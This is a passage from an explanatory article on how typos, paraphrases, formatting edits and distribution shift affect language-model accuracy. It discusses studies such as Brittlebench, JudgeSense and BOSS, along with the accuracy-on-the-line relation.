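Training on a mix containing 500 examples of each edit avoided most of the loss in accuracy. Accuracy on unedited statements was 72.6 percent, almost unchanged, and the model kept most of its gains on negation, numbers and places. But accuracy on typos and paraphrases was slightly lower than before any of this training, and accuracy on tables from unfamiliar subject areas fell from 62.3 to 59.2 percent. Training on the edits one after another worked less well, because the model tended to lose accuracy on the earlier ones.

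Gupta and colleagues then tested an edit that was not in the mixture, swapping nearby words so that "born inside of the U.S." became "inside born of the U.S." Before training on any edits, the model got 79 percent of these statements right. After mixed training, it got between 71.6 and 74.6 percent, depending on the number of examples. The paper still describes mixed training as improving robustness to unseen edits, apparently because 500 examples of each type gave a slightly better result than 100. With only about 100 test statements, chance could account for much of the drop, but there is no sign that robustness carried over.

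Larger models of that period seemed to transfer better when the edits were in the prompt. When GPT-3.5 was given a description of typos and worked examples, half of them with typos, its average accuracy across all five kinds of edit rose from 57.6 to 67.1 percent. Worked examples without any edits had already raised the average to 64.2 percent, so most of the gain didn't come from the typos.

### Training on varied token splits

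Subword regularisation is the tokenisation equivalent of noise augmentation. The training program splits the same text differently on different occasions, instead of always using the canonical split. One method is to skip some of the tokeniser's merges at random. In the earlier example, a tokeniser needed six merges to turn "pencils" into one token. If the program skips each merge with a probability of 10 percent, the word stays whole 53 percent of the time ($0.9^6$), and otherwise the model receives it in smaller pieces.

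This could help some models with unusual splits more than others, since some, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, already handle them well without it. The method also has drawbacks for clean text. Broken-up words take more tokens, so the model trains on less text for the same amount of computation. It also trains less on the canonical splits that nearly all user text will produce.

Training on varied splits would therefore help people using an ordinary chat assistant mainly if it also made the model more robust to typos. This is plausible because models seem to process resplit and misspelt words in similar ways, but RoBERTa's results on swapped words are a reason not to assume it. A fair test would train two models on the same text with the same amount of compute, vary the splits for only one of them, and compare both on misspelt and clean questions.

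## Do common edits still change the answers of strong models?

Web text is full of typos, stray spaces, rephrased questions and untidy layout. If exposure makes a model robust, edits like these should have little effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens of such text. If the failures these edits cause are ordinary errors, they should also become rarer as models improve.

### Common kinds of edit, rare strings

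A kind of edit can be common even though almost every string it produces is rare. People often hit a neighbouring key, but few have typed "expkains" for "explains". A model may still recognise the word if it has learned the pattern from similar typos.

The number of edits in a text also matters. Maya's pencil problem has 18 words besides its numbers. If people mistyped one word in 50, independently each time, about a quarter of those who typed the problem would make exactly one mistake, and only about one in 50 billion would mistype half the words or more. The true share with that many mistakes must be higher, because some people type badly and their mistakes cluster. Even so, a researcher who applies a common kind of edit very heavily can produce text that hardly anyone would write.

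Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates human typing errors. It uses neighbouring keys on each language's keyboard, places typos more often in long words and on later letters, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. English readers judged 10 of 15 sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 when the typos ignored the keyboard. The language models also performed better with the realistic typos, possibly because similar ones appeared in their pretraining data. That fits the rarity view, though typos that ignore the keyboard may simply be harder to read.

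### Brittlebench

The broadest recent test of common edits comes mainly from researchers at Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways:

- Word-level edits: typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, and the deletion of small words such as "of".
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
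- Added context: a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrase: a rewording by GPT-4o, which changed the vocabulary, the grammar or anything it liked.

An edit counted as preserving the meaning if the original answer was still correct and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest edits, and all but five (99.8 percent) passed. In one of the failures, the edit had split the phrase "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94 percent of the time.

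Few studies check their edits this carefully, but the check only shows that a careful reader could still answer the edited questions. The default settings gave every word a 50 percent chance of a typo, so the misspelt questions are more like the one-in-50-billion version of Maya's problem than the common one.

The table shows each model's accuracy on unedited questions and how many points it lost to the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks:

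| Model | Unedited accuracy | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
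| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Putting quotation marks around Llama-3.1-8B's prompts caused the largest average drop, about 21 points. Word-level edits lowered every model's score, and the two commercial models lost about as much as small open ones. Size helped only a little. Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but lost just 1.7 points less.

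Paraphrases did much less harm to most models, and both Llama-3.1 models did slightly better with them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language, which would fit the finding that models do better with more common words. GPT-5 was the exception. It lost 5.66 points, but that figure is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval ran from 0.69 to 12.35 when the researchers resampled the six benchmarks.

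A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. This figure overstates the effect because it counts even a swap between two neighbours, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new orders. Models with nearly equal scores would sometimes swap places on a second run without any edit. Adding spaces around punctuation barely changed the order, with an average correlation of 0.91, but padding with line breaks changed it substantially, with an average of 0.63.

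### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and how much from the questions. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of its wording. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

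The first term on the right is large if some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is large if the model's answer to the same question is right or wrong depending on the wording. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers question A correctly under all four wordings and question B correctly under two. It is right six times out of eight, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance is 0 within question A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within question B, an average of 0.125. The remaining 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions. The brittleness score is the within-question share of the total variance, 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

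For most of the open models, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance. For the commercial models it was more than a quarter.

A model can improve and still get a worse brittleness score. If the model now answers question B correctly under three of the four wordings, the variance from wording falls from 0.125 to 0.094, but the total variance falls by a larger proportion, to 0.109, so the score rises from 67 to 86 percent. A model that always fails the same half of the questions gets a perfect score of 0 percent. The score measures the share of variance that comes from wording, not how many errors an edit will cause.

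The score also cannot separate wording from chance, because the team ran each version only once. A model that answered question B by tossing a coin, whatever the wording, would on average produce much the same variance. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the wording share as an upper limit. Chance may matter most for GPQA, where wording accounted for over half of the variance, because the questions are very hard and models that don't know an answer may be guessing. The researchers instead suggest that models have reached similar levels of competence on such benchmarks, so robustness is what still separates them.

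### Chance and the choice of the worst edit

The losses reported for the most damaging edit in each group are larger than those from a typical edit. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points from runs of extra spaces, but 4.28 from typos and 1.92 from merged words. Its average loss over the six word-level edits was 3.2 points, and GPT-5's was 5.5. Picking the largest of several noisy measurements also tends to overestimate the loss, even if all the edits are equally harmful.

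Researchers can separate the effect of wording from chance by repeating the original prompt as well as rewording it. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with 25 language models judging other models' output. Each judge evaluated 880 items under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and did so twice for each instruction. If a judge repeats its verdict 95 percent of the time under identical instructions and 90 percent of the time under reworded ones, the rewording has lowered agreement by 5 percentage points.

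Wording matters beyond chance, at least for judging. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks tested, and on two of them the drop exceeded the study's threshold for practical importance. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones in the same family.

The subtraction can make an erratic judge look insensitive to wording. If a judge often contradicts itself under identical instructions, its agreement is already low and can't fall much further when the wording changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where a judge's agreement with itself was below 90 percent. They also withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers and inflated the disagreement for every judge.

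### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Some evaluations take the option to which a model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of letting it write one. Others search the model's written response for an answer in a fixed format. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that these methods cause much of the reported sensitivity, because a new prompt can change how a model expresses its answer without changing the answer.

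One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates when its answers were scored by comparing option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and another language model marked them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent between templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A language model isn't always needed as the marker, since scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, were about as stable with a marking program that recognised equivalent expressions.

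*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Scoring several wordings of each answer option instead of one narrowed the measured gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and 0.3 to 1.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of how well models choose the continuation of a passage.

The objection applies to parts of Brittlebench, whose scoring program accepted only an option letter inside a particular tag. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7 percent when the prompt contained worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so many of its responses probably contained no answer the program could read. The 21-point drop also left this model below 25 percent, so it is poor evidence that quotation marks affect what a model knows.

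Brittlebench's results on arithmetic problems raise the same suspicion. Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.8 percent on its unedited GSM8K questions, whereas *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 percent for the same model on a sample of 100. Adding context such as a persona raised the Brittlebench score to 65.6 percent, and a persona seems more likely to have changed how the model laid out its answers than how well it did the arithmetic.

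Some formatting errors are real failures, though. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level edits reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 percent because the model copied the broken spacing into its code, writing things like "numbe r". The code couldn't run, even though a person could see what it was meant to do.

Typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results. The same three edits lowered it by 2.8 points in a separate analysis that excluded questions where the program couldn't extract an answer, so failures to extract answers may explain part of the loss. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the separate analysis apparently also pooled all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight.

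The best evidence against the conclusion of Hua's team comes from their own data. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, so strict scoring could not have caused the differences. The answers to 73 percent of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template, while correctness depended on the template for the other 27 percent, a share that rose to 48 percent on GPQA. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling should not have contributed much either.

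Hua and colleagues present the 73 percent as evidence of stability, and it is consistent with each template having a small effect. If each of the other 11 templates independently changed the result on 3 percent of questions, about 28 percent of questions would show a change. The templates changed only the instructions and the format of the options, so this study doesn't show that models are robust to typos in the question.

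### Where a typo falls

Zhu and colleagues edited about one word in ten, which is closer to ordinary bad typing. Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5 percent of unedited GSM8K problems. Replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys lowered its score to 70.6 percent, and swapping adjacent characters lowered it to 56.9 percent. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" made the prompts longer but only lowered the score to 84.0 percent, so prompt length is not the main problem. Unlike fillers, typos break the original words into unusual tokens.

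The position of the typos also matters. The team took problems that contain an irrelevant sentence and swapped characters either in the relevant text or in an equally long irrelevant part. Typos in the relevant text lowered the scores of four open models by 21.0 points on average, and typos in the irrelevant text lowered them by 2.5.

Swaps were most harmful when they hit numbers. Among problems that a model had originally solved, 77 percent of answers became wrong if a swap hit a number, compared with 33 percent if it didn't. But swapping the digits of a number changes the problem's meaning. If "12 pencils" becomes "21 pencils" in Maya's problem, the correct answer becomes 56, and nobody could tell that the writer meant 12. Some answers that this study counted as wrong were therefore correct for the edited problem.

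Zhao, Liu and colleagues avoided this by keeping typos out of every number, whether written in digits or words. They tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages, and mathematics was still among the tasks where scores fell most. The Qwen models' average score on multilingual arithmetic problems fell from around 40 percent to around 27 percent when 70 percent of the words had typos. On a reading test, the same models fell from just over 50 percent to about 45 percent when only a tenth of the words had typos. Typos at that rate hardly affected scores on deciding whether one sentence entails another.

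Larger models lost a smaller share of their scores. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 percent and the largest 3.7 percent. Models were generally more robust in languages with a lot of training data, as they were with non-canonical tokenisations.

Exposure during training might also explain why some typos do more harm than others. Zhu's team tested Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K problems containing either swapped characters or the character confusions that scanning software produces. The model scored 91 percent with scanning errors and 79 percent with swaps, even though the scanning errors broke words into more tokens. The researchers think the tokens left by scanning errors are more familiar to the model, but they didn't count how often tokens from either kind of typo appear in any training data, and the comparison used only 100 problems.

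### The same problem in a new story

*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) rewrote 130 competition-style mathematics problems with new stories and variable names but kept the numbers the same. This avoids the larger numbers that complicated GSM-Symbolic. Of 34 models, 28 scored lower on the 520 rewritten versions than on the originals. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B lost 11.5 points and Qwen3-32B lost 4.4. GPT-5 fell from 97.7 to 96.9 percent, a loss equivalent to one of the 130 problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points.

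The strongest models therefore had almost no trouble with these rewordings. The other models' drops in accuracy are harder to interpret, because the models may have trained on the original problems, which came from public collections, and because some of the rewrites may be faulty. In the paper's example, two people walk 16 and 12 dogs, and the solution depends on moving some dogs from one walker to the other. In the rewrite, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob gives some of his to Alice. Signed copies don't add to her first editions, so the literal answer is 8, but the paper counts only 5 as correct. The researchers say they checked the rewrites by hand, which shows how hard it is to reword a math problem without changing its meaning.

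Differences in the paraphrases used may also explain why results for small models conflict. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing science questions lowered the scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), controlled paraphrases raised or lowered nine small models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by at most 2.2 percent.

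### Later models and longer reasoning

A model that reasons at length could in principle notice a typo, work out the intended word and check its answer, but the evidence that this helps is mixed.

Romanou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning. With unreadable answers excluded, accuracy on unedited questions rose from 92.0 to 93.0 percent, and the loss from edits fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The edits raised the error rate from 8.0 to 10.8 percent without written reasoning and from 7.0 to 9.4 percent with it, an increase of about a third in both cases. Reasoning seems to have reduced errors on edited and unedited questions in roughly the same proportion, as we would expect if the errors after an edit were ordinary ones.

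Zhu's team found the opposite with a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Typos from neighbouring keys reduced its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 90.8 to 81.5 percent with reasoning turned off, and from 90.5 to 75.8 percent with reasoning set to high. Swapped characters reduced it by 5.0 and 8.7 points respectively. These tests used a subset of 100 questions, compared with 1,000 per benchmark for the open models, so the larger losses with high reasoning may partly be due to chance. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that a model that reasons longer has more opportunity to build on a misreading.

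Reasoning helped considerably when irrelevant text was placed before the question, an edit more like padding than a typo. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 became much more stable when they raised its reasoning from none to low, but going from medium to high did not further reduce the worst losses. At the high setting, calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. GPT-4.1, an older model, also became more stable when told to think step by step. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average change that the added text caused in its probability of answering a question correctly fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, after correction for chance.

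GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these studies. Zhang's team found it the most consistently stable of the models they ran without reasoning, and its average accuracy changed by less than one point on each of four benchmarks. But on the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions with the largest drops, its probability of a correct answer fell by 10 points on average, compared with 26 points for GPT-5.4. Different models did worse on different questions, with no correlation between models on average, so badly written questions are unlikely to be the cause.

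However, a more accurate model can also be more sensitive to irrelevant text. The researchers followed Olmo 3 through its training and found that supervised fine-tuning barely changed its accuracy but made it considerably more sensitive. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, raised both its accuracy and its sensitivity. Qwen3.5-9B and a Gemma 4 model also became more sensitive after post-training. If these are ordinary errors, they should become rarer as a model's accuracy rises, as they did from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The effect of post-training doesn't fit this pattern, which suggests that sensitivity also depends on how a model reached its accuracy.

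## Does robustness to edits predict robustness to distribution shift?

Romanou and colleagues found that common edits still lower the accuracy of strong models by several points. Some models lose much less than others, and someone choosing a model for the lace school would want to know whether those models also handle unfamiliar subjects better. Researchers have to measure both kinds of robustness on the same models to find out, but most studies measure only one.

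### Three measured shifts

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built BOSS, a benchmark that covers five language tasks. Each task has one large dataset for training and ordinary testing, and three test sets from other sources. In one experiment, they trained T5-large, an older Google language model, to classify Amazon product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. It classified 90.9 percent of new Amazon reviews correctly, but only 75.2 percent of sentences from film reviews and 49.9 percent of tweets.

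When researchers edit a question, they can compare the model's answers to the original and edited versions and count how many change. They can't do this with product reviews and tweets, because the tweets aren't edited versions of the reviews. The 41-point drop could come from unfamiliar language or from tweets being harder to judge, even for people. A new subject also doesn't always lead to a low score. The same model scored 92.7 percent on IMDb, another collection of film reviews, though the lack of neutral reviews probably helped.

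In another BOSS task, a model learned to find and label names in Wikipedia sentences. Its F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its finds that are right, was 79.9 on Wikipedia and 48.0 on legal documents. The legal dataset labels every specifically legal name "miscellaneous", so some of the drop may be due to concept shift, a change in the rule for assigning labels.

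Speech transcripts are closer to edited text, because they contain misspellings, split words and wrong words, and each has a clean counterpart. But the errors come from the process that supplies the text, and they would affect every question in a service that relied on that process. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.0 percent of questions about written passages correctly, and 49.5 percent when speech-recognition software had transcribed the same passages from audio.

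### Accuracy on the line

The best-known result on predicting accuracy under shift comes from image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models on both familiar and shifted data. It plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, and for many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a line.

The line appears most clearly after a change of scale. Let $A_P = 1 - R_P$ be a model's accuracy on familiar data and $A_Q = 1 - R_Q$ its accuracy on shifted data. The researchers applied $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to both and fitted

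$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P)$$

If $a = 0$ and $b = 0.7$, a model with 95 percent accuracy on familiar data should score 87.5 percent on shifted data, and one with 99 percent should score 94.8 percent. Both models lose accuracy under the shift, but their ranking doesn't change.

The quality of the fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for:

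| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | A new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test photographs with random noise in every pixel | 0.44 |

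Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line but not off it.

Effective robustness is how far a model lies above the line:

$$A_Q - \Phi\big(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P)\big)$$

In the example above, a model that scores 95 percent on familiar data and 90 percent on shifted data has an effective robustness of 2.5 points. The measure separates robustness to shift from general performance. It also seems fairly stable. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) reports that six fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained language model had similar average effective robustness over 15 shifts, though these runs don't show how much pretraining matters.

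The fog in the table is an edit to existing photographs, while the new collection is a distribution shift. Accuracy on each follows accuracy on the original test almost perfectly, so the two must also correlate with each other, at roughly 0.99, even if robustness to fog had no special connection with robustness to new photographs. A study that finds a correlation between accuracy on edited data and accuracy on shifted data in language models has the same problem, because better models tend to score higher on everything.

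### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes of points form round clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy

$$A_P = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centres a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting the new values gives

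$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P) + \frac{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term is only about $\beta/(\gamma\sigma\sqrt{d})$, and every classifier lies close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

This argument fails if someone chooses $\Delta$ after looking at the classifier. Its direction can then align with $\theta$, and the last term no longer shrinks as $d$ grows. Miller and colleagues compare this to adversarial robustness, which can differ widely between models with similar ordinary accuracy. If language models behave at all similarly, accuracy after random edits should track ordinary accuracy much more closely than accuracy after the most damaging edits does.

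The relation also failed to hold in some real cases. Models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95 percent accuracy had accuracies ranging from about 50 percent, or chance, to 95 percent on images from a new hospital. For the random noise in the table, the fit improved from 0.44 to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on shifted data.

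Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models to a different line, possibly because that data contained information about the shift. This matters most for language models, whose training data include small amounts of almost every kind of text.

### BOSS and the edited comments

Yuan and colleagues looked for the same relation in language models fine-tuned on one dataset. The relation was linear for classifying sentiment, recognizing names and most of the tests on toxic comments. For answering questions about a passage, accuracy on shifted data rose slowly at first and then faster. For entailment, it first fell and then rose, which the researchers attribute to models learning shortcuts such as word overlap before they learn the task. In the example they plot, however, shifted accuracy stayed between about 28 and 38 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers,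 so this model had hardly learned to handle the shift at any stage.

These shifts are also harsher than usual, because the team preferred datasets on which accuracy fell the most.

One test set, AdvCivil, broke the pattern. Yuan and colleagues made it by editing online comments until a model misclassified them. The better a model did on the original comments, the worse it did on the edited ones. The team suggests that the more accurate models relied more on shortcuts, which the edits removed.

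The different proportions of toxic comments in the two sets may explain part of this result. T0-3B, which had no training on these comments, scored 10.6 percent on the originals and 80.9 percent on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 89.7 and 20.2 percent. We would expect this pattern if T0-3B called nearly every comment toxic, LLaMA-7B called almost none toxic, and toxic comments were rare in the original set but common in the edited one. If so, a model that starts calling more comments harmless would score higher on the originals and lower on AdvCivil, regardless of how the edits affected it.

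BOSS also provides some evidence on whether training against small changes helps with shift. EDA adds copies of the training text with words randomly replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted. It changed accuracy on tweets from 49.9 to 48.0 percent and on film reviews from 75.2 to 75.8 percent, and it lowered ordinary entailment accuracy from 89.4 to 65.6 percent. FreeLB makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the numbers that represent words during training. On the 11 shifted datasets that the paper doesn't describe as adversarial, it raised seven scores and lowered four, with an average gain of 0.7 points. It gained 6.1 points on AdvCivil, one of the four adversarial datasets. FreeLB therefore seems to improve robustness to edits but hardly help with shift, though the AdvCivil gain is uncertain because the paper gives the ordinarily trained model's score on that set as 57.5 percent in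 one table and 50.7 in another.

### Language models tested on both

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of robustness more directly in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B on two benchmarks of edited text and on two datasets they assumed to be out-of-distribution, one of product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and one for medical diagnosis. The abstract reports no correlation between the two kinds of robustness for Llama-2-7B, a negative correlation for Llama-2-13B and a positive one for Mixtral.

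We can't use these correlations to choose a model, because the researchers calculated each one within a single model. They tried a few ways of having the model clean up or rewrite the input before answering, and checked whether the methods that helped with edits also helped with distribution shift. One method lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy on edited prompts from 77.4 to 58.3 percent but raised its accuracy on Flipkart reviews from 75.7 to 80.5 percent.

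Each trend line rests on three or four methods per benchmark. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that the best method on each benchmark got 1 and the worst got 0, so a 4-point gap between best and worst counts as much as a 20-point gap. One medical accuracy score of 60 percent is probably a misprint for 16 percent, because recall is 16 percent there and equals accuracy everywhere else in that table. The researchers say that a single benchmark strongly affected the negative result.

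Before any rewriting, the three models ranked in the same order on one of the edited benchmarks (70.7, 77.4 and 80.2 percent) as on medical diagnosis (14, 21 and 37 percent). Differences in general capability are enough to explain the matching order. Yang and colleagues don't compare the edited scores with scores on unedited text, so we can't tell from their results which model the edits hurt least.

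The experiment on speech transcripts shows how a general improvement can look like robustness. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its internal states on the transcripts became more like those on clean text. Accuracy on the transcripts rose from 49.5 to 58.3 percent, almost the original model's score on clean text. But accuracy on clean text also rose, from 60.0 to 67.9 percent, so the gap narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. The original model was also sensitive to typos, since misspelling 5 percent of the words in MMLU questions lowered its accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. But results from one model aren't enough to tell whether models with one of these weaknesses tend to have the other.

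Some other evidence is less relevant than it sounds. Kumar and Mishra describe OODRobustBench, on which models that resisted attacks better on familiar data also resisted them better on shifted data. Both scores measure resistance to attacks, so the result doesn't show whether that resistance predicts performance on shifted data without attacks. The out-of-distribution test in *aiXamine* (2025), a service for testing language models, rewrites existing sentences in unusual styles, for instance by changing "do" to "doth". Many of the rewritten sentences may well be rare text, but the test still measures robustness to edits, so a correlation between its scores and those from a typo test would not be evidence about new domains.

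Even robustness to one kind of edit may not predict robustness to another. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares six kinds of edit in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models and notes that earlier evaluations give limited evidence on whether effects are shared across kinds of edit. Li and colleagues cite methods that helped models handle one kind of unusual input but made them worse at handling another.

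### A study that could decide it

None of these studies compares many models and also removes the effect of general capability. A study that did both would need several dozen language models from different developers and three versions of the same task: ordinary questions, the same questions after random edits, and questions from a new domain. The researchers would fit one line predicting accuracy on the edited questions from accuracy on the ordinary ones, and another predicting accuracy on the new-domain questions from the same baseline. They would then check whether models above the first line also tend to be above the second.

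Suppose two models both score 90 percent on ordinary questions, but when the questions are edited, one scores 88 and the other 80. If, across many such pairs, the model that scores higher after edits also does better on questions about lace, a buyer can use an edit test to predict which model will handle lace better, which ordinary accuracy can't show. If the models in these pairs do equally well on lace, the edit test doesn't help the buyer choose between them for that topic.

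If a model scores low by chance on the ordinary questions, it will appear to be above both lines, because both predictions will be too low. This alone would create a correlation, which the researchers should prevent by using a separate set of ordinary questions for each line. They should also not count ten versions of one model as ten independent cases, since models from the same family share most of their training.

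The choice of edits and domains would matter too. Robustness to typos might predict accuracy on tweets, which contain many typos, but not on contracts. Testing several edits and domains would show whether there is a general kind of robustness or only links between particular edits and particular domains.

### Why shift is harder to measure

Anyone can add a typo to a question and see whether the answer changes, but a researcher has to know what a model trained on to claim that a new domain is a shift. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large Stanford comparison of models, notes that measuring robustness to distribution shift requires information about the training data and labels for the domain of each text. The project included test sets in varieties of English from Jamaica, Kenya, Singapore and elsewhere. Researchers can use these to show that a model predicts one variety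 less well than another, but whether Jamaican English lies outside the model's training distribution depends on how much of it the developers collected.

Yuan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested GPT-3.5 on BOSS. GPT-3.5 scored below the fine-tuned T5 on Amazon reviews (85.6 percent) but far above it on tweets (68.3 percent). It may have trained on many tweets, and perhaps on the test set. They conclude that the only shift anyone can confirm for such models is a shift in time, using text written after the developers collected the training data.

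However, collecting test data at a later date doesn't guarantee much of a shift. A word problem written today may look just like one from 2015. If the new questions are about recent events, the model may fail because it lacks the facts rather than because the language is unfamiliar. A good test would use new kinds of text but ask questions whose answers are in the text.

Another obstacle is that questions from a new domain need new answers, often from experts, whereas a meaning-preserving edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) partly solves this by predicting accuracy under shift from how often different models agree with each other, which can be measured without correct answers. The prediction is useful only for shifts where models' accuracy has a linear relationship with their in-distribution accuracy.

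### Detecting unusual inputs

An operator who can't measure a shift in advance may still notice it when it arrives. *At the Edge of Understanding* describes a detector that uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that tries to rebuild a model's hidden state $x$ from a small number of features. The detector's score is

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

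where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt state, $s$ is the typical rebuilding error, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is how often that feature is active on training text. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing, while one that is active once in a thousand times adds 6.9 times its strength. The score is therefore high when the state is hard to rebuild or uses rare features.

For the small model trained on stories without typos, the average score was 527.9 on clean text and 568.7 when half the words had a typo. With typos in 20 percent of words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for training text, although the model had essentially never seen a typo. An in-distribution edit should be even harder to detect. For example, changing 12 pencils to 14 gives an ordinary question, so a detector that flagged it would have to flag most other questions too.

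Detectors also differ in which texts they rate as unusual. On the same misspelt stories, this score had a correlation of less than 0.09 with each of two standard measures.

A weak detector can still be useful for detecting shift, because shift affects a whole stream of questions. If scores for lace questions are half a standard deviation above normal on average, a single score shows very little. But the average of 100 independent scores would be five standard errors above normal, and the operator could be fairly sure that something had changed. Someone would still have to check a sample of the answers to find out whether they had become worse.

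*DA3* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that text edited in deliberate attacks is easier to detect when it differs more from ordinary text.

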